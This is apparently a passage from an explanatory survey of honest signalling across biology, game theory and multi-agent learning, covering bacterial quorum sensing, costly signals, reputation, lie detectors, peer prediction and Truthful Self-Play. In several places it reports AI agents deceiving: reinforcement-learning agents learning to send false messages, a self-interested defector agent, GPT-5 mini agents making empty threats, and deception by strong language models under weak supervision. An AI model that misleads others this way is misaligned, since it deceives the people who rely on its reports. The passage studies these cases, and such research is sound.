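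In the Lausanne experiments, robots' lights became more reliable as relatedness rose. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, studied the same question in living cells. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases signal molecules, which prompt cells to make more of the signal and enzymes that digest food outside the cell. A high concentration of the signal indicates many neighbours, which is when the enzymes are most worth making. Any nearby cell can absorb the digested food, so a mutant that makes neither signal nor enzymes can live off the others.

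Popat and colleagues grew each population in ten tubes and founded each tube with one, two or ten colonies. After 24 hours they mixed the tubes together and picked colonies for the next round, so tubes that had grown well contributed more founders. They continued for 20 rounds, or about 120 generations, with five populations per treatment. A mutant that stops signalling can exploit its neighbours in a tube with ten founders, but in a tube with one founder it has only its own descendants to live off.

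With ten founders per tube, growth, enzyme production and the activity of a signalling gene all fell below the level of the original strain. With one founder they rose above it, and with two they didn't change significantly. The rise with one founder helps rule out the possibility that signalling was declining in every treatment, and fastest with ten founders because selection works more efficiently there.

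Earlier theory predicted that cells at intermediate relatedness would coerce their neighbours, sending extra signal to make the neighbours produce enzymes while making few themselves. Popat and colleagues showed that coercion could benefit a cell, since adding synthetic signal increased the advantage of a mutant that neither signalled nor responded. But no coercive strain evolved, and cells at low relatedness both signalled less and responded less. Popat and colleagues suggest that the feedback between response and signalling makes it hard to evolve more of one and less of the other. The kind of dishonesty that appears can therefore depend on how the signalling system is built.

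Another treatment kept relatedness high but added synthetic signal throughout, which made the signal a poor guide to the number of cells. Activity of the signalling gene fell here too, so interference can weaken signalling even between close relatives.

The comparison with blind robots is a better test of strategic concealment than the bacteria are, because those robots could light up without penalty. Making the bacterial signal uses resources, so a silent mutant would save resources even if no other cell responded.

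### Why lies have to be expensive, but honesty doesn't

In the changed two-state game, truth-telling was an equilibrium as long as sending m₁ carried a large enough penalty in state B, where it is false. In state A, where it is true, sending it could carry no penalty or even a side benefit.

Biologists have argued for decades about whether honest signals must be costly. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that elaborate traits such as a peacock's tail are reliable signals because they handicap the males that carry them. Models published by Alan Grafen in 1990 seemed to confirm the idea, which became known as the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call it erroneous and trace how it became the leading explanation for honest signals.

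Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general argument against it. A signaller asks for an amount z of some resource and gets a benefit B(z). The receiver would be willing to give ẑ if it knew the signaller's true quality. Signalling also has other effects on the signaller's fitness, T(z), which the model adds to the benefit. The signaller will ask for exactly ẑ if

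T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − [½B″(ẑ) + ε](z − ẑ)² + …

where ε is positive. The second term cancels the temptation to ask for a little more, and the third makes ẑ the best choice nearby. D is what an honest signaller gains or loses by signalling. It may depend on the signaller's quality but not on how much it asks for, so it has no effect on the choice.

For example, if the benefit equals the amount received, the total is ẑ + D − ε(z − ẑ)². With ẑ = 0.4 and ε = 1, a signaller that asks for 0.6 is 0.04 worse off than an honest one, which asks for 0.4, whether D is −0.2, zero or 0.2.

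Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues agree in *Honest signalling made simple* that signals stay honest because of what signallers would lose by deceiving, regardless of what they lose by being honest. One of their examples is a paper wasp, *Polistes dominulus*, whose facial markings indicate fighting ability. The markings probably take few resources to produce, but a weak wasp with a strong wasp's markings suffers extra aggression from other wasps. If every wasp is honest, none suffers this extra aggression.

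In the remaining, fairly narrow dispute, Számadó and colleagues want biologists to abandon the handicap approach altogether, while Chisausky and colleagues defend handicaps as one mechanism among several. Chisausky and colleagues reject the claim that every costly honest signal must be a handicap, and they add that theory can't show which mechanisms are common in nature. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment with human participants that compared the two accounts and supported trade-offs that differ between high-quality and low-quality signallers.

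A cost that is the same for every signaller can also keep signals honest if some signallers gain more from the response. A hungry chick benefits more from food than a well-fed one does, so begging that is equally risky for both may be worthwhile only for the hungry chick. In the changed two-state game, the sender gains 1 from being believed in either state, so a flat cost did not make its signals more honest.

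Costs can also rise with the size of the lie. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's game. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, use a simple version in which a sender that reports x in state ω loses

(a − ω − b)² + k(x − ω)²

where k sets how expensive lying is. If the receiver subtracts a fixed amount from each report, the sender's best exaggeration matches that amount when it equals b/k. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, a sender in state 0.4 reports 0.5, and the receiver subtracts 0.1 and recovers the state. Cheap talk with the same bias could convey only three ranges.

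Every report here is literally false, but the receiver learns the truth. This works only away from the ends of the range. Near the top, senders run out of higher reports, so several states share a report. If k were only 0.05, the exaggeration would be as long as the whole range, leaving no room for it. Zhang and Zhu therefore find equilibria in which the receiver learns the exact state in one region and only a range of possible states in another.

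A designer who wants honest agents doesn't have to penalize every message. Penalizing only false messages would leave honest senders no worse off, but someone has to be able to tell which messages are false.

### Partial honesty when signals are cheap

John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game shows what happens when lying carries a penalty too small to rule it out. A chick, which is either needy or healthy, can beg for food, and its parent chooses whether to feed it. The following numbers satisfy the general conditions set out in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015).

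A quarter of chicks are needy. A needy chick loses 0.8 if it isn't fed, a healthy one loses 0.4, and the parent loses 0.3 by feeding either one. Parent and chick each value the other's payoff at half their own. Feeding a needy chick is therefore worth 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.3 it loses, while feeding a healthy one is worth only 0.2. A healthy chick still wants food, because it would gain 0.4 and count its parent's loss as 0.15, for a net gain of 0.25. A needy chick's net gain is 0.65.

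If begging costs between 0.25 and 0.65, only needy chicks beg and the parent can feed every chick that does. When begging costs less than 0.25, this honest equilibrium disappears, but a partly honest one called a hybrid equilibrium takes its place.

| Cost of begging | Which chicks beg | Chance that a begging chick is needy | How often the parent feeds a begging chick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.65 | All needy chicks | 100% | Always |
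| 0.1 | All needy chicks and one third of healthy ones | 50% | 40% |
| 0.01 | All needy chicks and one third of healthy ones | 50% | 4% |

When begging costs 0.1, a healthy chick that begs has a 40% chance of gaining 0.25, so on average it does equally well whether or not it begs. The parent is also indifferent between feeding a begging chick and not feeding it, since the chick is needy half the time and feeding it is worth 0.3 on average. Begging is still informative, because only 25% of chicks overall are needy. As the cost falls towards zero, begging remains just as informative, but the parent acts on it less often.

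When costs keep signals honest, the receiver can end up worse off than with no signalling. If begging costs a chick 0.25, the parent gains 0.4 from feeding a needy chick and loses 0.3, but it also counts half of the chick's begging cost, or 0.125. That leaves the parent with a net loss of 0.025, so it would do slightly better if chicks couldn't beg and it never fed them. Kane and Zollman cite work showing that silence is sometimes better for both sides than fully honest, costly signalling.

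Elliott Wagner and others found hybrid equilibria in several games, and Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger showed that they are a general feature of games with partly conflicting interests. Kane and Zollman compared how easily honest and hybrid equilibria evolve. They generated 1,000 random versions of the chick game with an honest equilibrium, and ran the replicator equation from 1,000 random starting populations in each. In almost half of the games, very few populations became honest. Populations reached a hybrid equilibrium far more often in a similar set of games where begging reduced the chick's fitness less.

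They then gave chicks both a low-cost signal and a high-cost one, so that the two equilibria existed in the same game. The hybrid equilibrium was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of games. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* analyses Spence's education model and also finds that full separation is unlikely to emerge, while partly informative mixtures play an important role.

These results fit observations of real chicks. Zollman told Scientific American that begging is easy for most bird species and doesn't attract predators. But Kane and Zollman's simulations leave out mutation and chance events, and they compare the handicap with only one alternative. They show that partial honesty evolves more easily than full honesty maintained by a handicap, but they don't show that partial honesty is the usual explanation for reliable signals.

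### How patient a sender has to be

A sender that expects to meet the same receiver again has a reputation to lose. Let g be the extra payoff from one successful lie, and let v be the value to the sender, in each round, of having its messages believed. The sender values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the receiver stops listening forever after catching a lie. A liar then gains g at once and loses v in every later round, a total loss of

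δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

Honesty pays if this is at least g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(g + v)

If a lie gains 3 and trust is worth 1 per round, δ must be at least 0.75. If the receiver catches only a fraction q of lies, the expected loss shrinks to qδv/(1 − δ) and the threshold rises to g/(g + qv). The discount factor can also stand for the probability that another round will follow, which gives the last column.

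| Share of lies the receiver catches | Minimum discount factor | Expected number of rounds at that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.857 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.968 | 31 |

False alarms raise the threshold further, because an honest sender may lose the receiver's trust anyway. If the receiver catches half of all lies but also mistakes 5% of honest messages for lies, δ must be at least 0.91. If it mistakes more than 12.5%, no value of δ is high enough. In general, with a false-alarm rate of f, permanent distrust can keep a sender honest only if (q − f)v is greater than gf. The receivers in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, which never trusted a sender again after accusing it, faced a similar problem.

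The threshold also assumes that the stakes are the same in every round. If a lie in one key round gains 30, δ has to be about 0.97 for the sender to stay honest in that round, even if it would tell the truth in every other round. The hostile senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment exploited this by telling the truth until the important period. If both players know which round is the last, a purely selfish sender has nothing to lose by lying in it.

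Uncertainty about a sender's motives can produce some honesty even when the sender's interests oppose the receiver's. *Honestly Dishonest* describes a 1985 model by Joel Sobel in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend with matching interests or an enemy with opposed ones. An enemy may tell the truth to look like a friend.

Punishing the sender also hurts the receiver, which loses the information it was getting from the messages. Both would then gain from starting again, and a sender that expects forgiveness has less to fear. The threat can also fail if the sender gains little from being trusted, as may have been the case for the GPT-5 mini agents that made empty threats.

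A learning agent that updates only on the current round's reward behaves as though δ were zero, however many rounds it plays. To learn that lying reduces its later rewards, it needs a training target that includes those rewards, and it has to observe or remember whether receivers still trust it.

*Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) shows that repetition can sustain honesty in the Sir Philip Sidney game even when receivers never find out which messages were false. One way is to track how often a sender uses each message. A parent that knows a chick is needy a quarter of the time could ignore the chick if it begs more often than that. The chick then has limited chances to beg and does best to save them for when it is needy, because food is worth 0.65 to it then and only 0.25 when it is healthy.

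This method works only if the sender gains more from being believed when its message is true than when it is false. In the changed two-state game, action a is worth 1 to the sender in both states, so a sender restricted to using m₁ half the time would have no reason to use it in state A rather than state B.

### Evidence that the receiver can check

Some signals are hard to fake. A spider that shakes a rival's web reveals its weight, because a light spider can't shake it as hard as a heavy one. Chisausky and colleagues argue that most signals of this kind can be faked, but that faking them harms the signaller. A red deer stag might grow a longer neck to deepen its roar, for example, but the harm to the rest of its body would outweigh the benefit. A signal is impossible to fake only if it displays the quality that the receiver cares about.

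A sender with verifiable evidence can still withhold it. Pawlick and colleagues trace the theory of this choice to Milgrom, Grossman and Hart, who studied senders that can stay silent but can't lie. Suppose a seller's product is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and a buyer pays what it expects the product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay 3, so sellers with products worth 4 or 5 would prove their value. The buyer would then pay a silent seller only 2, so a seller with a product worth 3 would prove its value too. A seller with a product worth 2 would do the same, and only a seller with a product worth 1 would have nothing to gain by disclosing.

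This chain stops early if disclosure costs something or if sellers sometimes have no evidence.

| Situation | Products whose sellers withhold evidence | What the buyer pays a silent seller |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and every seller has evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure costs 0.6 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure costs 1.2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Disclosure is free, but half of sellers have no evidence | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |

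In the last case, sellers of poor products can hide among those that have nothing to show. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* studies several informed parties that try to influence the same decision. Competition between them limits how much they can manipulate the decision-maker, but when reporting is costly, they typically never reveal everything. The decision-maker may even do better by barring one of them from reporting.

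The receiver also has to treat silence as bad news. A naive buyer that keeps its original estimate of 3 after silence gives sellers of the two worst products no reason to speak. Trained receivers would have to learn this inference from experience with senders that withheld evidence.

Lies can also be partly detectable. Pawlick and colleagues add a detector to a cheap talk game in which the sender always wants the receiver to guess the state wrongly. The detector sounds an alarm more often after a false message than after a true one. The game would be ordinary cheap talk if the alarm were unrelated to whether the message was true, and would resemble a game with verifiable disclosure if the alarm were perfect.

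The equilibria are easy to work out when there are two equally likely states with equal stakes. The three detectors in the table score the same on one common measure, the rate of alarms after lies minus the rate of alarms after true messages.

| Alarms after true messages | Alarms after lies | How often the sender tells the truth | How often the receiver is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
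| 20% | 80% | Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 70% | 25% | 75% |

With the first detector, the receiver believes every message that doesn't set off an alarm and disbelieves five sixths of those that do. A true message misleads the receiver when it sets off a false alarm and the receiver disbelieves it, which has probability 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25. A lie succeeds whenever there is no alarm and one sixth of the time when there is, so its probability of success is also 0.25. The sender therefore tells the truth partly because false alarms can make the receiver reject true messages.

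Pawlick and colleagues prove more generally that detectors which catch many lies but often raise false alarms encourage truthful messages, while those that seldom raise false alarms encourage false messages. Their numerical results suggest that the receiver does best when the rates of missed lies and false alarms are equal. A high rate of truth-telling is a poor measure of success, because the rate differs by a factor of three between the first and third rows of the table, but the receiver does equally well in both.

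When one state is much more likely than the other, the receiver ignores both the message and the alarm, so the detector makes no difference. A more accurate detector can benefit a deceptive sender, because the sender's gains needn't match the receiver's losses.

### Paying for reports that predict a peer's

Receivers often can't check a report against the truth, but they may be able to compare it with someone else's report about the same thing. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser turned this comparison into a payment rule called peer prediction, which rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report.

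For example, two agents inspect a machine that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each privately sees a good or bad sign, which is correct 80% of the time. An agent that sees a good sign should expect the other to see one with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After a bad sign, that probability is 0.32. A program converts each agent's report into the corresponding prediction of the other's report, then gives the agent a reward equal to the natural logarithm of the probability it had predicted for what the other agent reported.

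The table shows the average payment to an agent that has seen a good sign. The payments are all negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

| What the other agent does | Payment for reporting "good" | Payment for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully | −0.63 | −0.90 |
| Always reports "good" | −0.39 | −1.14 |
| Always reports the opposite of what it saw | −0.90 | −0.63 |

If the other agent is truthful, an agent earns 0.27 more by being honest than by lying, even though nobody ever learns the machine's state. An agent that would gain 1 from a lie would stay honest if the program multiplied the payments by at least 3.7.

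Honesty is one of several equilibria. If both agents always report "good", neither gains by changing, and each earns more than it would if both were honest. If both report the opposite of what they see, they earn exactly as much as if both were honest. The rule makes honesty stable once both agents are honest, but agents that start with random messages could settle on any of these equilibria.

The rule also works only if the agents' observations are related. If the signs were correct only half the time, both reports would give the same prediction and earn the same payment. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests language-model systems on research in economic theory, describes a scheme that tried to obtain honest grades through peer prediction. It compared each grade with a quantity constructed to be independent of what the grader had seen, so it couldn't reward honesty, and the system's reviewer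 rejected it.

### Truthful Self-Play

Ohsawa (2023), in *Truthful Self-Play*, applied peer prediction to reinforcement learning. The method scores each message by how well it predicts what another agent then does. If agent i sends message zᵢ and agent j takes action aⱼ, the score is

log π(aⱼ | zᵢ)

where π is the policy that all the agents share. Agent j acts partly on its own observations, so a message that describes the situation accurately should predict its action better than a false one.

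The training program gives each agent an added reward equal to its score minus the average score. If three agents score −0.2, −0.5 and −1.1, their added rewards are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. These always sum to zero, so they change which agents do well without changing the group's total. Agents therefore can't all raise their added reward by agreeing on an uninformative code, as they could in the machine example, although this alone doesn't rule out such a code. Ohsawa calls the added rewards imaginary rewards because the program stores them as the imaginary part of a complex number. A weight β sets how much they count.

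A small game shows how large β has to be. Two agents try to name a state that is 0 or 1, and each sees it with probability λ. Each earns c if both are right and nothing if both are wrong. If only one is right, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. When c is below 1, an agent that knows the state gains by misleading a partner that doesn't know it, and Ohsawa shows that ordinary self-play leads both agents to always send false messages. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, their combined reward averages 0.65 when both lie and 0.97 when both are honest.

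For this game, Ohsawa uses a simpler penalty that applies when the partner's action contradicts the message. Honesty wins if

β > (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ

which is 0.125 in the example. If each agent saw the state only 20% of the time, β would have to exceed 2. An uninformed partner simply follows the message it receives, so a lie contradicts its action only when it has seen the state for itself. Peer prediction is weakest where the receiver depends most on the sender.

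Ohsawa also tested the method on larger tasks. In predator-prey, agents with limited vision search a grid for prey. Those that reach it split the reward, so an agent that reveals the prey's location may have to share. In traffic junction, cars with limited vision try to avoid collisions. Two more tasks used the strategy game StarCraft. The table shows the average reward, with the standard deviation over three runs, for a network called IC3Net that can learn when to withhold messages.

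| Task | Ordinary self-play | Truthful Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 3 agents | −1.03 ± 0.06 | −0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Predator-prey, 5 agents | −2.44 ± 0.18 | −2.34 ± 0.21 |
| Traffic junction, 5 cars | −4.35 ± 0.72 | −3.93 ± 1.46 |
| Traffic junction, 10 cars | −17.54 ± 6.44 | −12.83 ± 2.50 |
| Traffic junction, 20 cars | −216.31 ± 131.7 | −132.60 ± 17.91 |
| StarCraft, exploration | −2.28 ± 1.43 | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
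| StarCraft, combat | −3.82 ± 0.39 | −1.72 ± 1.55 |

Truthful Self-Play did better in every task, but with only three runs each, several of the differences are too small to mean much. The clearest improvement is in predator-prey with three agents, where Ohsawa also found that the method made agents send their true internal state more often. The traffic results are less informative about deception, since drivers who want to avoid a collision have little reason to mislead one another.

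Ohsawa proves that the method converges to the best possible outcome for the group, but the proof makes the strong assumptions that all agents use the same policy and that the rewards treat them symmetrically. The scoring also depends on the shared policy, which it uses to judge what an honest message would have predicted. Blumenkamp and Prorok's defector, which had its own weights and pursued only its own reward, would violate both assumptions. Somebody also has to impose the added reward on every agent, which is possible in a laboratory but harder among agents with competing owners.

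*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when the supervisor is too weak to judge their answers directly. The method scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer, and the models don't need to share a policy. The paper reports that the method resists deception by strong models. Like any peer prediction scheme, it rewards agreement with what others are likely to say. If the models share a mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar text, a model that repeats the mistake could score better than one that corrects it.
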